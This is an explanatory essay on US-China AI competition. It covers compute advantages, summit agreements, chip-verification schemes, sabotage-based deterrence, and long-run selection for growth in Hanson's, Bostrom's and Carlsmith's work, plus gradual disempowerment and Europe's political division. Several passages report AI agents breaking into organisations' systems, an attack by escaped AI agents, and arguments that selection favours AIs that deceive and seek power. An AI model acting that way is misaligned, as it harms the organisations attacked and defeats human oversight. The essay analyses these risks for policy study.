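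### Whether a ninefold advantage makes slowing down affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, considers what the United States would lose in a slowdown that China did not join. Under the proposed slowdown, companies would limit the computing power they use to develop better models but keep deploying the models they have. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a lead of a few months in research.

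As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Since doubling the number of experiments does not double the pace of discovery, this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good.

The estimate fits a rule in which speed grows with the square root of computing power. By that rule, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 per cent of its own computing power. With 57 per cent, twice what the Chinese lab has, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 per cent left for safety, security and other work.

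Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, including ones that defend its networks. Suppose China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine. If each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models, 17 times China's 0.5. This assumes that American companies share one research effort. If four of them each matched China's research separately, the ratio would be 14.

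Parrack adds that a slowdown might lose little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect themselves against spies. If China can steal a finished model, or train its own on an American model's answers (distillation), a research lead can disappear quickly.

One objection is that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If China had four equal labs and merged them, the merged lab would have 4 units of computing power against 3.5 at the leading American lab, so the American lab would be slightly slower even without a slowdown. A ninefold national advantage in computing power does not help research much if rival companies divide it.

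Export controls might also fail. If Chinese computing power doubled every year relative to American, the ninefold American advantage would be gone in a little over three years. After a one-year slowdown, the United States would still have 4.5 times as much computing power as China, but an open-ended slowdown might last until the advantage was gone.

The United States could also lose its research lead by accident, because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. If China got three months ahead and the American lab then went back to working 1.9 times as fast as China, the American lab would catch up in a little over three months. But it would have that speed advantage only if both sides' models were equally good. A better Chinese model might speed up Chinese research enough to cancel the advantage, in which case a small mistake about the size of the lead could have serious consequences.

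The argument is convincing for a slowdown that lasts months and that American companies can end quickly, but weaker for one that lasts several years. It also depends on Washington keeping its chip controls, which are a large part of why many Chinese commentators distrust the idea.

### How the proposals look from China

In his September call for a slowdown, Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. Qi's article in the state-run Global Times quotes Chinese experts who think that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop both want to contain China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

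Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators read the September summit in a similar way. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

State media have their own reasons to describe American policy this way, and American companies did slow down a little in 2026, contrary to Ma's prediction. But the suspicion is easy to understand. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, and in the good one the United States tightens export controls and disrupts distillation. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed in that scenario. A Chinese official could reasonably answer that by then China would have lost most of its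 bargaining power.

If both countries halved their research, the United States would still have nine times as much computing power as China. China would be safer from an accident, but not from the United States, which could start racing again with the same advantage. The Baruch Plan gave the Soviet Union a similar reason for suspicion in 1946. China would find it harder to dismiss an offer as containment if it included American limits that Chinese inspectors could check.

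### What the presidents agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes these talks as the first under the Trump administration. Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two written commitments, which set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

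The American and Chinese texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. But *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, did not use it. Berkowitz also points out that neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it must tell the other.

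The channel could still be useful after an accident, though it would do nothing to slow the development of AI agents that could cause one. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems this summer, a quick call could persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*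 (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

On television the next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

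| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Written | Written | What it should produce |
| Incident channel, September | Written | Written | What to report, and when |
| Human control of AI, November | Trump's remark about guardrails | Written, as a proposal by Xi | What control would require |
| People in military decisions, November | Bessent's interview | Not mentioned | Which decisions, and how to check |
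| Limits on developing AI | None | None | Everything |

An earlier promise was narrower and clearer. After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House said in writing that both leaders wanted people to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise included a way to check it. A military can require a person to approve a machine's recommendation but allow only ten seconds to do so.

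### How inspectors could check a limit on AI

A treaty could limit how many advanced chips a country uses for AI research, or how much computing power goes into training any one model. Chips are the easiest part to check because they are physical objects and large models need very many of them. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips can use as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, so each government can already find most of the other's largest sites without permission.

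Inspectors would then have to count the chips. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare sales records with the serial numbers in each building. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips listed for a site were missing, a random sample of 300 from the list would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones.

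This requires access but no new technology, and it works only for chips on the list. The list would omit smuggled chips and any that a Chinese factory had not reported, so inspectors would have to visit chip factories as well as data centres.

Knowing where the chips are does not show how they are being used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of how the model was trained. An inspector picks a snapshot, asks the developer which training run it came from, repeats a short part of that run and compares the results. To hide a forbidden model, a developer would have to produce a false training record that led to the same snapshot.

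Rival governments cannot yet rely on this way of verifying training. They would need chips that neither side could tamper with, and a place to repeat the training where inspectors could not copy the model. Training has also become harder to tell from ordinary use, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating and grading answers, which can look from outside like serving customers.

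Better methods would also make any fixed limit on computing power less effective over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a treaty has to halve its limit every year to keep that ability out of reach. Eventually the limit would cover clusters small enough to hide in an ordinary office building. Counting chips could therefore delay that ability by several years, but it could not support a permanent ban by itself.

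The problem Coe and Vaynman describe with arms inspections also applies to AI. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, what its military customers want, or where the cooling system is easiest to attack. Governments could start with measures that reveal little, such as counting chips from outside locked cabinets, as New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures before the two governments need them. Otherwise, they may agree to stop in an emergency but have no way to prove that they have done so.

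### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think the two countries could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this arrangement, if one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, the others will sabotage its project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then hack a data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to seek dominance. A 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project also relied on threats of sabotage.

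In the first column of the payoff table, a country gets 90 from racing alone and 50 from mutual restraint. If a sabotaged project would leave it with 30, the threat of sabotage removes the incentive to race only when the rival has at least a two in three chance of stopping the project in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposal on nuclear deterrence, but a bid for superintelligence would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. It might consist of a slightly larger training run each month, or a better algorithm developed in an ordinary office, and no single step would justify a war. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that people cooperate badly when they do not know where the danger begins. A government deciding when to bomb a data centre would face the same difficulty, with much less time to learn.

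The threat of sabotage may also weaken as the race goes on. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear submarines can strike back after an attack. If one country's AI is getting better at defending its networks, or if that country is moving its chips underground, the other may conclude that it will soon lose the chance to attack. That gives it a reason to strike early, perhaps at a project that was never meant to achieve dominance.

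Even a successful attack might only delay a project, because the developer could have copies of the model elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to train it. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, so a government might doubt that its rival would do it. Secret sabotage is less dangerous but also less of a deterrent, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and the victim may not recognise an attack.

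Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the threats clearer, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Clearer threats would help only if each country could also tell what the other was building. A government that cannot distinguish a hospital's computers from a superintelligence project could ignore a real danger or attack the wrong building. To avoid both mistakes, it would need much of the information that treaty inspectors would collect.

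## Growth as the thing competition selects for

A race between countries can end in an accident or a war. But competition might also remove most of what people value without any disaster, if the groups that spend the least on anything besides growth grow fastest and eventually hold almost everything. In Alexander's example of the island of rats, this kind of selection put an end to art.

### A small difference in growth

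Suppose two groups share the world's wealth. The Savers start with 1 per cent of it and reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The Spenders spend a tenth of their growth on things they enjoy, such as music and long holidays, so their wealth grows by 2.7 per cent.

The Spenders start out 99 times as rich as the Savers, but the Savers gain on them by 0.3 per cent a year. The Savers therefore draw level after ln(99)/0.003 years, which is about 1,530 if growth compounds continuously (about 1,575 if it compounds once a year). After the same time again, the Savers hold 99 per cent of the combined wealth.

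In the table, energy use grows in step with wealth. People now use energy at about one 20-trillionth of the rate the sun emits it.

| Year | Savers' share | Total wealth (start = 1) | Energy needed, in suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 750,000 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 17% | 630 billion | 0.03 |
| 1,530 | 50% | 1.7 billion billion | 86,000 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 1.4 trillion trillion | 70 billion |

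After about 1,125 years, the economy needs all the energy the sun produces, and the Savers still hold less than a quarter of the wealth. Even a thousandfold improvement in energy efficiency would postpone this limit by only about 250 years.

Other stars could supply more energy, but not at this pace for long. By year 2,000 the economy needs a large share of the stars in our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across. Somebody who set out at the speed of light on the first day would have travelled only 2,000 light years. Territory that expands at a fixed speed cannot keep up with exponential growth. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes this point about growing populations. The volume of a sphere whose edge moves outwards at the speed of light grows by 3 per cent in its hundredth year, but by only 0.3 per cent in its thousandth.

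Whether the Savers catch up with the Spenders depends on the total amount of growth, however long it takes. They catch up only once they are about 90 billion billion times as rich as at the start, and if growth ends sooner, they never do. But they need much less growth if the Spenders give up more of theirs. If the Spenders give up half their growth instead of a tenth, the Savers catch up in about 300 years, when they are only about 10,000 times as rich as at the start.

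### The frontier

Once growth depends on new territory, arriving first is an advantage. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who spread from star to star. Their craft, which he calls seeds, land near stars and grow into colonies that launch seeds of their own. Dust and radiation destroy many seeds on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever gets there first keeps it. Colonists differ in what they want, and their descendants tend to want what they wanted.

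Suppose one colony grows for 1,000 years and then launches 1,000 seeds, of which 100 survive. Another colony launches after 700 years, when it can produce only 100 seeds, and sends them so fast that just one survives. The second colony has far fewer descendants, but its surviving seed starts the next colony at least 300 years earlier. After ten generations, its descendants are more than 3,000 years ahead and occupy the frontier.

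Colonists who can expect more than one successor colony can give up some of that excess to travel faster. Hanson therefore finds that at a stable frontier, on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. If a colony has resources R, each seed uses C of them, and one seed in A survives the journey, the colony can expect R/(CA) successors. The frontier moves at the highest speed that keeps this number at 1 or more.

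Frontier colonists would put nearly all their resources into travel. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger at every point along the way lets one in a million survive. A colony would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed to make it that much safer. Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation.

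Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight. One survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. He suggests that a wave of colonists could have passed through long ago and missed our solar system. The wave should still be visible somewhere as a wall of activity, but astronomers have not found one.

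He compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. If he is right, the fastest colonists win the frontier but take only what supports rapid growth. They leave most of the starlight and the stars' matter, which slower colonists with other aims could use. Hanson mentions that slower waves are possible but does not work out what they would do.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, so evolutionary pressure has plenty of time to work. At 50 light years a trip, crossing the galaxy takes about 2,000 generations. If people instead sent probes straight to distant galaxies, there might be only one or two generations, and the probes would mostly do what their builders intended.

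Hanson's colonies do not coordinate with one another either. In 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked him whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

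### Minds without pleasures

Hanson's colonists give up comfort and safety. Bostrom asks what might happen if competitors could also give up parts of their minds. He supposes that people can copy themselves onto computers, becoming "uploads", and that companies sell individual mental skills. An upload might pay them to do its arithmetic, then to choose its words, and finally to decide how it should live. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient ones. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious, and so nobody benefits from the wealth.

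In another scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Games, friendship and art disappear because workers who spend all their time on drudgery outcompete those who don't.

Competition has so far produced creatures who enjoy games and friendship, but Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence that it will continue to, because people now live in conditions that evolution has not caught up with. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Children also take about fifteen years to grow up, so the economy has long grown faster than the population and people have become richer. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every month, there would be about 4,000 times as many after a year, and no economy could grow fast enough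 to maintain their average income.

Art might survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and a good poem shows that its author is clever. Bostrom replies that uploads need not attract mates, and that an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might prove its quality with fewer resources than a poem would take. Display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

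Bostrom does not predict either scenario. The empty society is possible only if efficient minds can do without consciousness, and nobody knows whether they can. Perhaps any mind that can plan and think about itself is conscious. Outsourcing would then leave a society that has experiences, though not necessarily pleasant ones.

People could also lose the competition while keeping everything they own. In the growth example, by the time the Savers catch up, the Spenders are nearly a billion billion times as rich as they were at the start. Spenders who care only about their own community have little reason to complain. Bostrom still considers such an outcome a disaster, because other groups would be using up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. His judgment depends on whether people should care how resources that were never theirs are used.

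### Saving now and spending later

The Spenders can also keep their 99 per cent by reinvesting everything until growth ends and only then starting to spend. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a general version of this idea to AI safety. The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

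Christiano assumed that if an AI with the wrong goals can gain influence over the distant future in some way, people with similar resources can gain about as much in a similar way. Someone who wants a universe of happy people and someone who wants a universe of paper clips need the same mines, computers and rockets until the last step. He meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and recognised that it could fail.

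In a race across space, a probe might lose very little speed by carrying instructions to build something worthwhile at the end. It has to carry machinery and a huge amount of information anyway, so the instructions would add almost nothing to its weight. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would arrive about ten years late after traveling 10 billion light years, and random differences in the length of its stops would probably matter more. The delay also can't keep growing forever, because the expansion of the universe has already put the farthest galaxies out of reach.

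On Earth, waiting would be harder. The Spenders would have to live like Savers for a thousand years or more, and their descendants would have to keep wanting the same things. Bostrom thinks advanced machines could copy their goals almost without error, but that learning and growth could still change those goals unexpectedly. The Spenders could still spend a little while they waited, though. If they used a thousandth of their growth instead of a tenth, the Savers would need about 153,000 years to catch up, and growth would end long before then.

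In the discussion below Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people might also fail to copy a good strategy because they didn't understand what a clever AI was doing. If AIs cared more about the distant future than people did, even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the future's potential value. Christiano shared some of this worry, and feared that people would give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

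Copying also works badly when each side can threaten a ruinous war. Suppose a war has a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything and gives each of two groups a 30 per cent chance of winning. Both groups value their own victory at 3 and destruction at 0. The tolerant group values its rival's victory at 2, while the fanatical group values its rival's victory at 0. The tolerant group expects 1.5 from fighting and gets 2 by giving in, so it gives in. The fanatics expect 0.9 from fighting and get 0 by giving in, so they fight. The tolerant group could make the same threats, but the fanatics would have no reason to believe them.

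### Property and early claims

Secure property would let the Spenders enjoy what they have. Bostrom doubts that property and markets alone would be enough, which is one reason he favours a singleton. Powerful competitors might steal property or get governments to pass laws in their favour. The Spenders' descendants might come to think like Savers. And people who want there to be poets in 10,000 years may free ride on one another.

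Existing property rights also don't cover unclaimed stars. Groups could agree on how to divide these stars and build the agreement into their probes, but they would have to do so before anyone launches a probe, because nobody can catch one that is already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

Once every reachable star has an owner, differences in growth may stop mattering. Each group would keep its share for as long as it could defend its stars. That would protect the Spenders if they had claimed enough stars by then, but if the Savers had claimed nearly all of them, their dominance would be just as permanent. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, a state of the world that becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

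Nobody knows whether owners could defend their stars. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he has met people who are confident that defence would be easier than attack in a war between stars, and that their confidence surprises him. If attack were easier, Jervis's security dilemma would apply in space too. Everyone would have to keep building weapons, and a group that spent its resources on music would be in danger again.

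### Values that cost something at every step

Waiting works if a group's values affect only what it does after the race. Carlsmith points out that some values hinder a group during the race. He imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When they reach a galaxy, they burn it all to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Colonists who want to fill galaxies with happy people cannot do the same without destroying the galaxies they came for. If they travel 10 billion light years 1 per cent more slowly than the locusts, they arrive about 100 million years later, and luck is unlikely to make up for that delay.

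Nobody could bargain with the locusts either, because they enjoy burning galaxies and would gain nothing from agreeing to stop. By contrast, if two groups burn galaxies only because each is afraid of falling behind, their race is a coordination failure, and both would gain from an agreement to stop. The only way to protect the galaxies from locusts is to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of prevention, which he finds frightening because whoever had the power to do it could also use that power to stop people from learning and experimenting.

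Carlsmith admits that he picked locusts because they suit his argument. His more ordinary examples are people who refuse to lie or steal, or who have to protect fragile human bodies. In a contest, these constraints put them at a disadvantage against a ruthless rival who doesn't share them. The disadvantage may be small, and honesty may even help if it makes others more willing to trade.

Also, selection can favour locusts only if somebody creates them or some group turns into them. That is a real possibility, because a group that starts to value growth for its own sake gains a slight advantage, which increases the more it values growth. But the process takes time, and it stops if all the territory has owners who can defend it.

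A universe of locusts might not be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and outwit their enemies, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and perhaps conscious. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about the locusts' world roughly as they feel about nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying.

### Economies that no longer need people

AI could bring similar pressures long before anyone colonises space. Dan Hendrycks, who co-proposed deterrence by sabotage, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over people. He reasoned that companies and armies would compete by handing work to AI, and that the systems that spread most would tend to be ones that deceive others and seek power.

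*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose control of their future even if each AI system followed its instructions. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's help. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Culture has always needed people to pass it on, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out. If AI can do the work, pay the taxes, staff the army and spread the ideas, these protections all weaken at once.

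Competition would push companies and governments in this direction even if their leaders disliked it. Suppose keeping people in charge of major decisions lowers a company's annual growth rate by 20 percentage points. Companies that leave those decisions to AI would then grow from 1 per cent of an industry to half of it in about 23 years. Physical limits on growth would take effect too late to stop them. Bostrom adds that competitors who see this coming may give up what they value before anyone overtakes them.

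In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy as a whole is thriving.

Ownership could prevent the extreme result, because a person who never works can still own shares in companies run by AI, and those shares can grow in value as fast as anyone else's. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes between labour and the values that direct it. He thinks human labour will become hopelessly uncompetitive, but AI could still work for human ends, much as a guard can protect someone else's children.

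But most people own little, so they would depend on governments to share out the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues point out that those governments would no longer depend on the people they supported. They compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens than states that live on taxes. Norway shows that oil wealth need not end democracy, but the country was already a democracy when it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

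In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in such scenarios organise hardly any opposition as catastrophe approaches. The scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but almost none that slow the process down. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Protest movements and political conflict could therefore change the course of events before the technology arrives.

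This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, but they say much less about how opponents might organise and win. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development support Jedlička, because they came while people still ran the companies and governments. However, an attack by escaped AI agents had helped to prompt the calls, and a gradual loss of influence might never produce such an obvious warning.

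Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning either. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over more and more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. They propose tracking other measures too, including how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

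## Unified China and divided Europe

Most remedies for a race reduce competition through treaties, laws or a single authority. But many writers, going back to Montesquieu and Hume, have credited competition between states with making the modern world free and rich. They compare China with Europe. One government ruled China for half to two-thirds of the years from 221 BCE to 1911, depending on how historians count. After the Western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, no ruler held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades, and by 1300 the continent had 114 independent states. China was richer for much of this time, but the Industrial Revolution began in Europe.

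### Somewhere else to go

The historian Walter Scheidel made the case at length in *Escape from Rome* (2019), which Koyama (2021) reviews in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*. On a divided continent, a ruler who overtaxes merchants or persecutes a religious minority may lose them to a neighbour. Scheidel writes that Europe offered "exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital" (quoted by the Cato Institute). Tolls also fell, because traders could take another route. At home, European kings could not raise much money without bargaining with nobles, cities and the Church, and parliaments grew out of this bargaining.

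The economic historian Joel Mokyr applies the argument to ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) and gives examples in a VoxEU column. When Italian authorities banned Galileo's books, smugglers took them abroad, and publishers in Leiden and Strasbourg printed them. Spinoza's Amsterdam publisher put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. China's Qing dynasty also persecuted writers, in what Koyama calls "literary inquisitions", but they had no other Chinese state to flee to.

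Mokyr thinks political division was not enough on its own, and that Europe also benefited from a single market for ideas. India, the Middle East and Africa were divided for much of their history too, and none of them industrialised first. Europe's scholars shared Latin, and printers and postal services carried their work across borders, so an author in a small state could find readers all over the continent. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that his steam engine was not worth making for just three counties, but was well worth making for the whole world.

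### The fleets that stopped sailing

The end of the Ming voyages is the stock example of what one central decision can do. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. Then the imperial court stopped the voyages. Columbus, by contrast, could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

Suppose any one ruler has a 20 per cent chance of backing a risky voyage. In an empire, where only one ruler decides, the voyage has the same chance of going ahead. If five rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one will back it is 67 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a project that should not go ahead. If five governments each have a 20 per cent chance of building a dangerous weapon, at least one probably will. Political division makes the weapon hard to stop, just as it made Galileo's books hard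 to suppress.

Scheidel calls the voyages "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making", referring to their launch as well as their end. He does not regard them as a missed opportunity. The emperor spent enormous sums on prestige, and the fleets brought back little or no material benefit. They mostly followed routes that merchants had used for centuries, and the court had a costly frontier to defend against the Mongols.

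Private Chinese merchants also kept trading overseas, often illegally. The Ming banned private sea trade in 1371, before Zheng He's voyages, and did not legalise much of it until 1567. This ban is a better example than the voyages because it applied to the whole coast for nearly two centuries. But smugglers and pirates constantly broke it, so even a Chinese emperor could not make everyone comply.

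### One frontier or several

If division helped Europe, its causes matter too, because they may have affected growth in other ways. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue that the direction of military threats decided whether a region united. China's most dangerous enemies were horsemen from the steppe, the grasslands to its north. Europe faced weaker enemies on several sides, including Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

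The model treats a region as a line, with people spread evenly along it and invaders arriving at one end or both. An army is strongest at the capital and loses strength with the square of its distance from there. Its cost rises with the square of its strength, so an army of strength 4 costs 16 and one of strength 8 costs 64.

Suppose the whole region yields 100 in taxes, a government has to stop invaders at the border, and an army loses 7 units of strength between the middle of the region and either end.

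| | A threat of 8 from one side | Threats of 4 from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| One empire with 100 in taxes | Puts its capital near the threat, pays 64 and survives | Needs a strength of 11 in the middle, which costs 121, and goes bankrupt |
| Two states with 50 each | The state facing the threat needs 64 and goes bankrupt | Each pays 16 and survives |

An empire could keep equal armies at both ends, but then either commander might break away. As Rome's enemies multiplied, its emperors set up several capitals, and the empire eventually split in two.

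China's capitals fit the model. For more than 80% of the years of unified rule, the capital was Changan or Beijing, both near the northern frontier and far from the centre of the population. Ko and colleagues also compared nomadic attacks with Chinese unity over about 2,000 years. Each additional attack in a decade was associated with a slightly lower chance of unity in that decade, but a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance in the long run. China averaged 2.5 attacks per decade, so the long-run effect is large.

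Ko and colleagues could not run the same test on Europe, because counts of its states exist only at hundred-year intervals. The model also does not explain why European states kept multiplying after 1100, when the outside threats had receded. Ko and colleagues suggest that the Church and independent cities had by then become strong enough to resist any would-be emperor.

### A continent of hexagons

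Jared Diamond popularised another explanation, that mountains and indented coastlines kept Europe divided. Critics replied that China is more mountainous. About a third of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested the idea by simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk, and gave each one its real terrain, climate and potential harvest. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE with every hexagon as a separate state. In each five-year period, neighbours may fight, most often over fertile land, and the winner takes one hexagon. Border hexagons sometimes break away, especially from states with long borders.

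A state's chance of winning a war depends on resources and terrain. On flat land in a mild climate, a state with 30 units of resources beats a state with 10 in three wars out of four. In a hexagon more rugged than 90 per cent of the others, the stronger state wins only one war in four, and two wars in three change nothing.

The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, up to the year 1500. They measured unity by adding up the squares of each state's share of the land, which gives 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. China's score passed 0.5 around the year 500 and was close to 1 by 1500, when Europe's was still about 0.2.

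They then changed the map. Making every hexagon equally fertile had little effect on the results. When mountains, seas and harsh climates no longer hindered armies, China still united first, but Europe followed a few centuries later. The two regions united at a similar pace only when they made both changes at once. China has a large, flat and fertile plain in the north, and whoever held it could usually overpower the rest. Europe's good farmland is scattered, and the Alps and Pyrenees stand between several of its richest regions.

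Adding the steppe to the simulation sped up Chinese unification only slightly. But *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) reports that in an earlier simulation by Peter Turchin and colleagues, horse warfare and distance from the steppe were the best single predictors of where large states formed. The plain and the steppe may both help explain unification, since China had both. Neither simulation tests whether division made Europe rich.

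### Low taxes and sudden collapse

Unity had clear advantages for ordinary Chinese people. In 1750 their government collected about 12 grams of silver per person in taxes, while European governments averaged 58 and England's took 109. These taxes equalled 6 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27 per cent in Europe.

Ko and colleagues' model explains this gap. Rival states need armies to hold their land against each other, even if nobody threatens them from outside. An empire has no such rivals, and if its army leaves some regions exposed to invaders, it can lower taxes to discourage people there from rebelling.

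An empire is vulnerable because it protects only as much territory as it must. Rival states are already heavily armed, so they tend to protect more, and if one falls, the others remain. When a Chinese dynasty fell, the whole country could suffer. Between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million. The collapse of the Mongols' own dynasty in the following century may have reduced it again by up to a quarter. Europe's only comparable loss after the fall of Rome came from plague.

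War was more frequent in Europe but often less destructive. Before 1750, five wars in China and two in Europe each killed more than five million people. Only the Thirty Years War (1618–1648) matched the worst Chinese wars. These death tolls are rough guesses, and hunger and disease killed most of the victims. The 1750 cut-off also makes European competition look safer than it was. China's Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 million people in the nineteenth century, but the two world wars, which grew out of rivalry between states, killed several times as many.

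Ko and colleagues conjecture that sudden population collapses also caused China to lose its technological lead, because much practical knowledge existed only in people's heads. Such knowledge would have grown slowly with the population and disappeared quickly when many people died. If they are right, unity held China back partly by making disasters larger, independently of censorship.

### Growth in spite of war

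Europe was already divided in 800, when it was poor and technically backward. China went on to develop printing, gunpowder and the compass, often under unified dynasties. In *Before and Beyond Divergence*, Rosenthal and Wong (2011) think nobody can date the point when European incomes overtook Chinese ones more precisely than "sometime between 1450 and 1800". Anyone who attributes Europe's lead to division alone has to explain why the benefit took centuries to appear.

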